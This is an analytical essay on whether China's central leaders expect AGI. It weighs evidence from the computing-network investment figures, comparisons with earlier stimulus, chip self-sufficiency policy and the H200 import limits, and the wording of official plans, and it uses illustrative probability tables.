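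At a press conference on 31 July 2026, the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, put new direct investment in computing networks at 4 trillion yuan for 2026–2030. He gave figures of more than 5 trillion for power grids and about 5 trillion for underground pipes. 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, reports that Jiang called the programme a major measure to expand domestic demand and said it would also create new sources of growth, improve efficiency and living standards, and protect security. In May, another NDRC spokesperson, Li Chao, had called these networks a powerful lever for domestic demand in the near term and a way to upgrade supply and demand over the longer run, as quoted in Xu's (2026) report for People's Daily Online.

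In 刘's report, the amounts for grids and pipes are planned investment, while the 4 trillion yuan for computing is an estimate by unnamed "relevant institutions". Because the NDRC expects enterprises to provide most of the investment in computing, the 4 trillion is largely a forecast of what companies will spend, and not an ambitious one. Rhodium Group's projections for AI capital spending in 2026 and 2027 add up to more than 2.1 trillion yuan. If the two estimates cover roughly the same spending, companies would invest more than half of the 4 trillion in the first two years, and the total could be reached without the programme causing any extra investment.

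The planned financing fits this reading. The Straits Times reports that government bonds and policy banks will pay for most public works such as flood control, while power, computing and telecommunications should rely mainly on corporate investment. The government therefore expects to spend relatively little of its own money on computing.

### Two trillion yuan, then four

A different total, 2 trillion yuan, dates from January 2025, when Shen Zhulin, a deputy head of the National Data Administration, said that building national data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year for five years (Zhu, 2025, *China to Finish Building National Data Infrastructure by 2029*). Computing was only part of this. CSET's translation of the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* describes a plan to make most of China's public data, data disclosed by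 companies and personal data searchable in a single catalogue by 2029. The work includes data identifiers, identity checks and secure networks, most of which need few AI chips.

The draft data-centre plan that Bloomberg described in June 2026 had the same total, which is why Trivium China called it old news. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. The total excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and adding the power grid could raise it to at least 5 trillion.

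Trivium was right about the number, but the plans behind it seem to differ. The January 2025 estimate covered data sharing as well as computing, and the guidelines called only in general terms for more central government investment and private money. Bloomberg's sources described a network of data centres that would be financed mainly by sovereign debt and state funds. Officials may have reused an old total for a narrower plan, or the two round numbers may match by coincidence.

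| | January 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year total | 2 trillion yuan | 2 trillion yuan | 4 trillion yuan |
| What it covers | Data sharing, networks, computing and security | A national network of data centres | Computing networks |
| Main source of money | Not specified | Sovereign debt and state funds | Enterprises |
| Spending by private internet companies | Unclear | Excluded | Probably included |
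| Status | Preliminary official estimate | Draft plan described by unnamed sources | Estimate by unnamed institutions, cited by the NDRC |

The rise from 2 trillion to 4 trillion yuan therefore doesn't show that Beijing doubled its commitment in a few weeks. Neither Bloomberg nor the NDRC divides the 4 trillion into 2 trillion from the state and 2 trillion from private companies, and state carriers are enterprises too. Bloomberg's description and the NDRC's could both be true if government debt and state funds supplied 1.2 trillion and companies of all kinds supplied the other 2.8 trillion. Adding the two totals to get 6 trillion would probably count some of the same data centres twice.

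### Comparisons with 2008 and 2020

China's best-known stimulus package was also worth four trillion yuan. The government announced it in November 2008, during the global financial crisis, and planned to spend it by the end of 2010. China's GDP in 2008 was about 32 trillion yuan.

| | 2008 package | Computing networks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 trillion yuan | 4 trillion yuan |
| Period | A little over two years | Five years |
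| Total as a share of one year's GDP | About 12.5% | Less than 3% |
| Annual spending as a share of GDP | About 5% | Just under 0.6% |

Relative to the economy, the 2008 package was about nine times as large per year. The 0.6% figure also overstates the stimulus from computing, because companies were already spending heavily on it before 2026.

Computing investment also looks small beside the current slump. China's fixed-asset investment over ten months fell 8.1% to 36.48 trillion yuan, a loss of about 3.2 trillion yuan. Rhodium projects that AI capital spending will rise by about 470 billion yuan in 2026. Even if all of that increase counted as domestic fixed investment, it would replace only about a seventh of the loss. Officials may welcome the contribution, but they can't reasonably expect computing centres to make up for the property market.

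The better precedent may be the "new infrastructure" campaign of 2020. In March of that year, as the pandemic was shrinking the economy, the Party's leaders called for faster construction of 5G networks and data centres. State media also listed AI among the campaign's fields. ChatGPT came out more than two and a half years later, so excitement about it can't explain the campaign.

The NDRC was still promoting data centres in May 2022. China Daily's *China plans major hike in big data investment* (2022) reports that an NDRC official expected investment in big data centres to grow by more than 20% a year from 2021 to 2025, and cumulative investment in related fields to exceed 3 trillion yuan. That was about 600 billion yuan a year, or 0.5% of GDP at the time. The new estimate is a third higher in yuan but only slightly higher as a share of GDP. "Related fields" may cover more than computing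 networks do, so the growth in computing itself could be larger.

The probability that leaders who don't expect AGI would approve a large data-centre programme is usually a guess, but this precedent helps estimate it. Chinese leaders promoted such a programme in 2020, when far fewer people anywhere thought AGI was near. That supports a high probability, such as the 0.8 in the earlier example, and a likelihood ratio close to 1.

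The precedent doesn't explain how much AI computing capacity China has added since. That capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The property slump had begun five years earlier and China was already in the habit of building data centres, so demand for AI services and the supply of chips are more likely causes of the jump.

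### Does stimulus explain the choice of AI?

Suppose an official has 10 billion yuan to spend and cares only about jobs. Replacing old water and gas pipes would employ construction crews and use Chinese steel and cement. The Six Networks programme includes 770,000 kilometres of pipelines, and the Straits Times reports hopes that these will create construction work, but mentions no such hope for the computing centres. A computing centre needs builders for a year or two, but even a large one usually employs at most a few hundred people afterwards.

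Chips and servers commonly make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre. If they accounted for 6 billion yuan of a 10 billion yuan data centre and the buyer imported half of them by value, 3 billion yuan would go abroad. Buying Chinese chips, which Beijing wants for other reasons, would keep more of the money at home. But if Chinese chip factories are already running at full capacity, another order may lengthen the wait for chips without adding much production.

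Manufacturing could still benefit considerably. Wen Bin, chief economist of China Minsheng Bank, told Xinhua that the policy banks' 800 billion yuan, together with infrastructure and urban renewal projects, could raise demand for electronics, electrical machinery and other advanced equipment. Investment in electronic circuit manufacturing rose 59.6% in the first ten months of 2026, though exports and the drive for self-sufficiency probably account for some of that. Computing centres can support factory jobs even if they employ few people themselves, but they aren't an obvious first choice for a government that mainly wants to put unemployed builders back to work.

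Investment in early 2026 is also evidence against the view that stimulus drives computing spending. Local governments issued special-purpose bonds more slowly in the first half of 2026, and most traditional infrastructure projects fell behind as a result, according to EY's mid-year review of the Chinese economy (2026). Investment in computing and telecommunications networks still grew quickly. If government bonds had been paying for most of it, it should have slowed too. A better explanation is that companies were buying compute with their own money and for their own reasons.

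Central planners have also tried to prevent data centres that nobody uses. A Chinese government action plan of July 2024 says that a city whose existing data centres are less than half full should in principle not plan new large ones. Officials who wanted construction for its own sake would have had no reason to write such a rule, and the planners wrote it three years into the property slump. The words "in principle" allow exceptions, however, and the idle centres that *Study Times* raised concerns about in 2026 suggest that local governments made many.

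Stimulus explains the timing of state support better than the choice of computing. The policy banks enlarged their financing tool by 60% in 2026 and spent the money in September and October, while total investment was falling. The NDRC has pressed officials to turn plans into construction quickly. China Policy's *infrastructure push holds steady as Beijing tightens its focus* describes infrastructure in 2026 as a major tool for stabilising the economy, but argues that Beijing has little appetite for another large expansion. None of this explains why computing should receive money that could have gone to pipes or hospitals.

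Chinese officials could reply that jobs were never their only aim. Jiang said computing would create enormous room for private investment, which matters a great deal to a government with falling revenue. If the state pays for 10 billion yuan of pipes, it adds 10 billion to its debts. If providing 1 billion yuan of land and power connections leads companies to build a 10 billion yuan computing centre that they would otherwise have put off, the state gets more investment for a tenth of the cost. The computing centre could then cost the state less per job even if it created only a quarter as many jobs. The argument fails if the companies would have built the centre anyway, and Rhodium's projections suggest that many would have.

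Officials also expect computing to make the economy more productive. When Shen presented the 2 trillion yuan estimate in 2025, his colleague Du Wei cited research institutions' estimates that a 10% increase in data flows could add 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but an official who believes them has a reason other than AGI to build computing infrastructure.

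According to Wright, the new official line appears to be that China's economy will grow by 4.2% a year until 2035, with advanced technologies supplying the necessary productivity growth. That would be a modest forecast for a government that expected AGI to transform the economy within a few years. But it is only slight evidence that the government doesn't expect this, because the growth path matches a political goal of becoming a "mid-level developed economy" by 2035, and planners would have little reason to publish a forecast based on AGI.

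The productivity motive explains the choice of AI much better than stimulus does, but it is harder to tell apart from an expectation of AGI. If the property market recovered, officials who wanted only to raise demand could stop supporting computing. Those who hoped for more productive factories and those who expected AGI would both want to continue.

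## Buying and building chips for self-sufficiency

An official who wants more productive factories and one who expects AGI would both want the best chips available. Yet the Chinese government has repeatedly stopped Chinese companies from buying American chips that the US government was willing to let them have. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government wouldn't approve large-scale imports, even though Chinese technology companies wanted them.

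No Chinese chip yet matches the H200, though it isn't Nvidia's newest AI chip. One H200 provides about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, the usual basis for Chinese statistics on AI computing power. The 600,000 chips would provide about 600 EFLOPS, more than a quarter of what all of China had in June 2026. Leaving that much compute in warehouses seems odd if the government expects AGI soon, but less odd if it mainly wants to stop depending on American suppliers.

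### How a threat to supply leads to spending

If Washington can cut off AI chips, any Chinese company that relies on them could lose its supply. The Chinese state responds by funding domestic chipmakers' expansion and making sure they have customers. Orders from those customers keep the factories busy, and the chipmakers make better chips as they gain experience.

Much of the improvement is in yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. For example, if a wafer cost 70,000 yuan to process and had room for 60 large AI chips, a 30% yield would give the factory 18 working chips at about 3,900 yuan each, and a 60% yield would give it 36 at about 1,900 yuan each. Engineers raise the yield mainly by processing many wafers and tracing the defects, so a factory with few orders improves slowly. Software also improves with use, because customers find bugs.

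Private companies left to themselves would probably buy too few domestic chips for the self-sufficiency effort to work well. A company that accepts a worse chip this year bears all the drawbacks of using it, while every later buyer benefits from the resulting improvements. Economists call this the infant-industry argument for protection. It justifies protection only if the industry eventually becomes competitive.

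The policy can also raise Chinese AI spending without adding compute. If a domestic chip costs 1.5 times as much as a foreign one for the same computing power, a company that moves half of its compute to domestic chips pays 25% more for the same amount of compute. An analyst looking only at total spending in yuan might mistake that increase for a sign of greater ambition.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

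| Date | What Washington did | Main effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the best AI chips and the tools for making them | Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market |
| October 2023 | Restricted those weaker chips too, along with more chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the H20, which was weaker still |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Chinese companies found it harder to build their own AI chips |
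| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Sales stopped until Washington relented in July |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 licences case by case | Approved Chinese companies could buy a much better chip |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies | Renting chips abroad became harder |

Washington has also tried to close indirect routes. The 2023 rules extended equipment licence requirements beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries (BIS, 2026).

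Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign data centres, and the November rule mainly targets this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 is rated at roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

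The same rule makes it harder for factories outside China to produce advanced chips for some designers that Washington hasn't approved. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reported a week later that Chinese AI chipmakers were forming partnerships with domestic suppliers and developing key technologies themselves. Industry insiders thought the rule might disrupt the supply of AI chips in the short term.

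The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It also banned and then permitted sales of both the H20 and the H200 to China. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude from these reversals that even a favorable American decision may not last. Companies can stockpile chips before a control takes effect, but this only postpones the shortage.

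### The chip fund and guaranteed buyers

China's main public investor in chips is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund. Its third phase, which also paid for the national AI fund, began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two phases combined. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and six big state banks supplied about a third of the money.

The first phase dates from 2014 and had about 139 billion yuan. The Chinese state had thus been investing heavily in chips for eight years before the American export controls of October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT a month later, so a belief that AGI is near can hardly explain the original decision to invest. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* argues that American policy spurred investment and innovation in Chinese chips, and that policy surely accelerated both.

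In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the Chinese government was planning up to 500 billion yuan in additional chip subsidies.

Orders may matter even more to chipmakers than the fund does. Spread over its 15-year term, the fund's 344 billion yuan is about 23 billion a year, though it will probably invest faster in the early years. Huawei alone expects about $12 billion (80 billion yuan) in AI processor revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

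The government has guaranteed some of these orders through rules for data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2025 Beijing began requiring data centres to buy at least half of their chips from domestic suppliers. Reuters reported in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) that stricter guidance in November limited new data centre projects with any state funding to domestic AI chips. Regulators ordered those less than 30% complete to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.

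*Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, interprets the ban as a sign of confidence in Chinese chips. The ban fits at least as well with a fear that buyers would otherwise choose Nvidia, since a government confident that its chips could win customers would have less need to ban the competition.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a target of at least 80% local supply for the planned national computing network. Trivium China summarised this as 80% domestic chips, but Bloomberg's sources spoke of 80% of "technology such as AI chips", which could include servers and networking equipment. The required share of Chinese chips may therefore be lower than 80%. If chips made up half the cost of that technology and everything else were Chinese, a network with 60% Chinese chips would meet the target. If the 80% applied to chips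 alone, this mostly state-funded plan would allow more foreign chips than the November 2025 guidance does.

Private companies that take no state money have more freedom, though officials put pressure on them too. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance has given domestic chips a larger share of its budget. Chinese technology companies now commonly do this, both to follow Beijing's call to buy at home and to reduce their geopolitical risk, which would be a reason even if Beijing stopped asking. Some also design their own chips, which TrendForce's *Global Capex Rises as China Builds AI Autonomy* (2026) describes as one of two tracks towards self-sufficiency, alongside buying from specialist Chinese chipmakers.

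But the same companies still want Nvidia's products. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with American export rules. At list prices, the cards were worth over $35 billion, about a quarter of the total Chinese AI capital spending that Rhodium Group projects for 2026.

### What Beijing allowed

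Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 almost as soon as Washington allowed them again. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025.

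The H200 was harder to refuse because it was far more powerful. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. On 15 January 2026, American regulators switched from presuming they would refuse H200 licences to reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

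That same week, Beijing blocked the imports. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* reported that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents the H200 was not permitted, and that officials had told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. One source called this "basically a ban for now". According to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), university research labs were one example of an acceptable buyer, but officials kept "necessary" vague, which left them free to change course without withdrawing a formal rule.

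Beijing relaxed its position in July. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a compromise that would temporarily ease the shortage of chips for training frontier models while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Companies had to explain why they needed Nvidia's chips instead of domestic ones. They also had to specify how many they wanted, and approvals might total fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The permission was for training, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

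By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators let them ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

Beijing still hadn't approved large-volume imports in early November. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026), so the halt isn't clear evidence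 of a further Chinese restriction.

Most of this history comes from unnamed sources, though several news organisations with different sources describe the same pattern. The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is less certain. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October, which would be fewer than 100,000 H200s at $25,000 each. Nvidia may have sold others earlier, or it and its distributors may still own much of the stock, but the 600,000 figure could also be too high.

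### The argument from refusing the best chips

Beijing leaned toward limiting imports of good chips, which suggests that its leaders don't expect AGI soon. If they thought AGI was likely within three years and would decide the balance of power, they should have imported every good chip they could get, because a Chinese chip industry that matured in the 2030s would arrive too late.

To see what this argument depends on, suppose a government must choose between two sources of chips. Foreign suppliers can deliver 100 units of computing capacity a year, but Washington stops them after the third year. Domestic factories can deliver only 40 units in the first year, but their output grows by 30% a year if they get all the orders. These figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that installed chips keep working.

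| Year | New foreign capacity | Foreign total | New domestic capacity | Domestic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 52 | 92 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 68 | 160 |
| 4 | 0 | 300 | 88 | 247 |
| 5 | 0 | 300 | 114 | 362 |

Foreign chips are ahead after four years, 300 units to 247, but domestic chips lead after five, 362 to 300. A government that thinks the contest will end in year three should therefore buy foreign chips, while one planning for year five or later should buy domestic ones. We can't tell from either choice whether the government expects AGI.

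The result also depends on when the cut-off comes. If Washington stops sales after one year, domestic chips are ahead by year three. A government with a three-year horizon might therefore refuse foreign chips if it feared an early cut-off enough. If the only possibilities are a cut-off after one year and no cut-off within three, domestic chips offer more capacity on average only if the government puts the chance of the early cut-off above 70%. That is a high threshold, even though Washington's reversals make a high estimate understandable.

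Some of the assumptions favour domestic chips. If foreign chips also improved by 30% a year until the cut-off, the foreign total would reach 399 and domestic chips wouldn't overtake it until year six. If we count all the computation the chips perform, instead of the capacity installed at the end, domestic chips don't overtake until year seven, because the foreign chips start work earlier. Total computation may be the better measure for a lab that wants to train as many models as possible before a deadline.

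Growth of 30% is not guaranteed either. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is already using more than 93% of its most advanced capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, and domestic high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Chinese chip executives have admitted they trail the leading edge in data-centre chips by five to ten years.

### Buying both

A government can import chips and build its own at the same time. It could allow half of the foreign imports, or 50 units a year for three years, while domestic factories still start at 40. Domestic output might then grow by only 20% a year, because customers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and investors would expect weaker demand for Chinese ones.

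| Total capacity | After year 3 | After year 5 | After year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign only | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Domestic only | 160 | 362 | 703 |
| Both | 296 | 448 | 667 |

Buying both foreign and domestic chips gives almost as much as buying only foreign chips after three years, and more than either alone after five. Buying only domestic chips doesn't give the most until year seven. A mixed policy therefore suits a government that expects AGI soon almost as well as one that doesn't, so we could infer little from it about which of the two a government expects.

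Arcesati similarly describes China's approach as a mix in which companies use foreign chips for more advanced tasks while Huawei and other domestic suppliers gradually catch up. The July decision to allow H200s for training fits this description well, but the small number of chips Beijing has let in fits it less well. Reuters found that several large companies had received about 10,000 each, whereas the American lab xAI was already running a cluster of about 100,000 comparable chips in 2024. A government in a hurry would also have good reason to pool the chips, but Beijing seems to have spread them across companies.

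The restrictions are harder to explain if Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they produce. Blocking H200 purchases then doesn't increase their sales this year, so China loses the compute without gaining much production experience. Beijing may be thinking of later years, since investors are unlikely to finance new factories if Nvidia might take their customers. It may also have wanted leverage in negotiations with Washington. The first explanation holds only if planners value production several years from now more than compute today.

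DeepSeek's experience shows that the policy can slow down a frontier lab. Tom's Hardware reports that the company was steered towards Huawei hardware for training and eventually went back to Nvidia's. Officials who shared its founder's goal of AGI and expected to reach it soon would have had little reason to slow the company down. In July, however, officials told DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy H200s, which suggests that the officials learned from the problem.

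### Distrust of foreign hardware

Chinese officials may also refuse American chips because they fear that someone could use the chips to spy on China or switch them off remotely. The regulator's complaint about the H20 concerned security, and the Straits Times lists cybersecurity among the concerns behind the July limits. Officials can have this fear whatever they believe about AGI, though a leader who expected AGI soon might feel it more strongly, since a hidden off switch would do the most damage during a decisive race.

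Security concerns can explain the ban in state-funded data centres, which may hold sensitive government data. They also fit Bloomberg's report that nine types of domestic AI chip passed a government security review in May 2026, which opened the way to wider use in sensitive sectors. But they don't explain the other limits well. Officials who thought the H200 was a serious danger would be unlikely to let ByteDance and DeepSeek use it to train their most valuable models, or to ask companies to justify their purchases by explaining why a Chinese chip wouldn't do.

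### A longer wait for AGI

Chinese leaders who believe that AGI will be decisive but expect it around 2035 would have an even stronger reason to build a domestic chip industry than leaders who don't expect it at all. They would fear that being cut off from foreign chips at the critical time could cost China the contest. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, argue that smuggling, renting foreign compute and copying the outputs of American models can help only partly, and that Washington can block them. In their view, China can compete with America on computing power in the long run only if it builds a self-sufficient supply chain for AI chips.

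The H200 restrictions can therefore be evidence against one kind of AGI expectation and for another. The earlier analyst, who gives a 20% chance that central leaders expect AGI, could split that evenly into a 10% chance that they expect it within three years and a 10% chance that they expect it in about ten. The middle column below gives a rough guess at how likely each kind of leader would be to restrict the H200 as Beijing has.

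| What central leaders believe | Before | Probability of the restrictions | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within three years | 10% | 0.3 | 5% |
| AGI in about ten years | 10% | 0.8 | 14% |
| No AGI expectation | 80% | 0.6 | 81% |

The probability that leaders expect AGI within three years falls by half, but the probability that they expect it at either date falls only from 20% to 19%. The chips in Hong Kong are therefore weak evidence that Beijing doesn't believe in AGI, as the second row shows.

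Even the fall in the first row depends on the 0.3 chance that leaders with short timelines would restrict the H200. They might do so because they feared an early cut-off, distrusted the hardware, or didn't realise how much their labs needed it. If the chance is 0.5 instead, the probability of short timelines falls only from 10% to 8%. The decisions may also come from ministries responsible for the chip industry, in which case they are better evidence of those ministries' priorities than of what Xi Jinping expects.

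China's chip import rules don't show when the labs expect AGI, because the labs don't control those rules. Goujon and colleagues report that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company was still committed to pursuing AGI. Leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named the shortage of compute as a main obstacle to competing with American labs.

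## What Chinese plans and leaders say about AGI

Official documents could show whether China's central leaders expect AGI, which budgets alone don't settle. A forecast in a central plan that AI would match people at most intellectual work by 2030, for example, would be better evidence than any number of computing centres. None of the leaders' major published texts contains such a forecast. Several contain a Chinese term that can mean AGI, usually once and in passing, and analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

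| Date | Text | Uses the term? | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Once, for a research topic | Leading the world in AI innovation by 2030 |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Yes | Developing "general" AI and an innovation ecosystem |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo on AI | No | Gaining an early lead, with China's own hardware and software |
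| August 2025 | AI Plus action plan | No | Adoption of AI across the economy |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Once | AI in industry and public services, and more compute |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | No | Growth, safety and global governance |

### A term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also refer to general-purpose AI, meaning any system that handles many kinds of task. Its last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" in the sense of "all-purpose", as in a universal charger. Ordinary chatbots already handle many kinds of task, and an official can support them without thinking that machines will ever match people.

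The ambiguity matters most for the Politburo meeting of April 2023. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, staged a debate in early 2025 between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. Both treat the meeting as the first time China's top leaders used the term. The Believer argues that the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI, because AGI was so widely discussed soon after ChatGPT's release. The Skeptic replies that they may have been thinking mainly of chatbots, and points to an article in *People's Daily* a couple of months later that explained the term.

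*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes the article at length and also concludes that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. The quotation supports this less well than Chan and the Skeptic suggest. It contrasts general AI with specialised AI, which can do only specific tasks, and gives as an example of general ability a system that combines text, images and speech, as commercial models now do. But it also equates general AI with "strong AI", a common name for AI with human-like understanding, and compares its reasoning to a person's. A reader in 2023 could have taken this as a description of a better chatbot or of AGI.

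The wording is clearer in a text from a June 2025 meeting, where the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". "General" there plainly means "not limited to one industry". Yet Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, takes the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. Johnson also counts the 2017 plan's goal of AI with "strong generalization capabilities" as an early reference to AGI. In machine learning, generalisation means working well on data the system didn't see in training, and engineers also want this from narrow systems such as spam filters.

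The Five-Year Plan is the best candidate for a real reference to AGI. After a list of technologies to encourage, its drafters added the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Xinhua's translators must have known by 2026 how foreigners would read that term. The clause also makes more sense as a reference to AGI than to general-purpose models, because Chinese companies already sell those and hardly need to explore how to build them.

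### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

Johnson argues that the AI Plus plan, with its target of more than 90% adoption by 2030, made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although he quotes no passage that uses the term. The plan's promise of a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and deep changes in the relations of production is better evidence for his claim. This is strong language for a Communist Party, because in Marxist theory the relations of production (who owns what and who works for whom) distinguish one type of society from another.

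Chan sees a closer parallel in Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread internet use through industry and public services. The targets fit his comparison better, because China could reach 90% adoption with the assistants already on people's phones. A leader who expected AGI by 2030 couldn't judge from that figure how close it was, but might still want the target as a way to prepare the economy.

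Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan contained the same Chinese term, but only in a line about mathematical models and theory. AI in general has become more prominent, with 52 mentions in the new plan against six in its predecessor, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in the expert forum that includes Schaefer's comments.

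The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in the plan's 140 pages. It speculates that the drafters didn't really understand what they were writing about. They may also have understood it well and thought AGI was decades away. Chorzempa notes that the drafters repeatedly use "accelerate" for AI but chose "explore" for AGI. The AGI clause has no date, budget or capability target. Its call to explore paths to AGI suggests that the drafters think AGI is possible, but leaves open whether they think it is near or decisive.

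Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the same forum, finds the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thinks their existence may be just as telling. Analysts disagree about the clause partly because they compare it with different plans Beijing could have written. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the last column starts from the earlier analyst's 20% chance that central leaders expect AGI.

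| What the plan might have contained | Probability if leaders expect AGI | Probability if they don't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AGI | 0.15 | 0.45 | 8% |
| A brief mention | 0.45 | 0.50 | 18% |
| AGI as a major goal with a target | 0.40 | 0.05 | 67% |

The clause barely changes what the analyst believed before the plan came out. Readers who expected no mention will see it as a big step, because 18% is more than twice 8%, and those who were waiting for a major goal will be disappointed.

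### Johnson's case and Chan's

Johnson, whose argument doesn't depend on a single word, thinks Beijing has two goals that support each other: breakthroughs in frontier models, which would give China its own general intelligence, and wide adoption, which brings growth and keeps the Party popular. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which of the two Beijing wants.

His strongest evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020, before ChatGPT, with support from the city government and the science and education ministries. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of humans, which is AGI by most definitions. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute set up an AGI centre to work on large models and the software that runs them. Research institutes like these are good evidence that parts of the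 Chinese state think AGI is possible, but not that they think it is near.

Johnson is less convincing on the top leaders. He says Xi's 2018 speech on AI "presupposed AGI ambitions" but concedes that Xi didn't use the term. He also translates 占领先机, from Xi's April 2025 remarks, as seizing "the decisive opportunity". The Chinese refers to an early opportunity, or a head start. Johnson added "decisive", and a belief that AGI would be decisive is one of the things he needs to show. But he deserves some credit for timing, because he described AGI as an explicit policy goal in October 2025, five months before it appeared in the Five-Year Plan.

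According to Brookings, China is running several races, most of them about putting AI to use, while the US is running one race to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise describes a strategy that puts long-term development first. Chan has set out the fullest version of this view, and repeated it after the Five-Year Plan came out. In April 2026, he told a US House committee that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chan is a Brookings fellow, so his view and the think tank's are closer to one opinion than two.

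He gives three reasons why Beijing might care less about AGI than Washington does. Many people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. They also don't think the first country to build it would win everything. And policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

The second reason matters most for judging budgets because it concerns whether AGI would be decisive. Chan's evidence comes from a conference at Tsinghua University, where Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said Chinese teams could quickly copy any method that others had shown to work. But Yao doesn't speak for the Politburo, and Johnson makes the same kind of inference when he cites the AGI forecasts of Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the Party-state believes.

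Chan thinks Beijing is not hiding its real aim, because officials use the term "AGI" openly and would probably have told private founders to stop using it if they wanted secrecy. This is a good argument that the word is not taboo, but a weaker one against the existence of a secret programme. A government could hide a laboratory while letting everyone talk about AGI, and sudden silence from the founders would itself attract attention.

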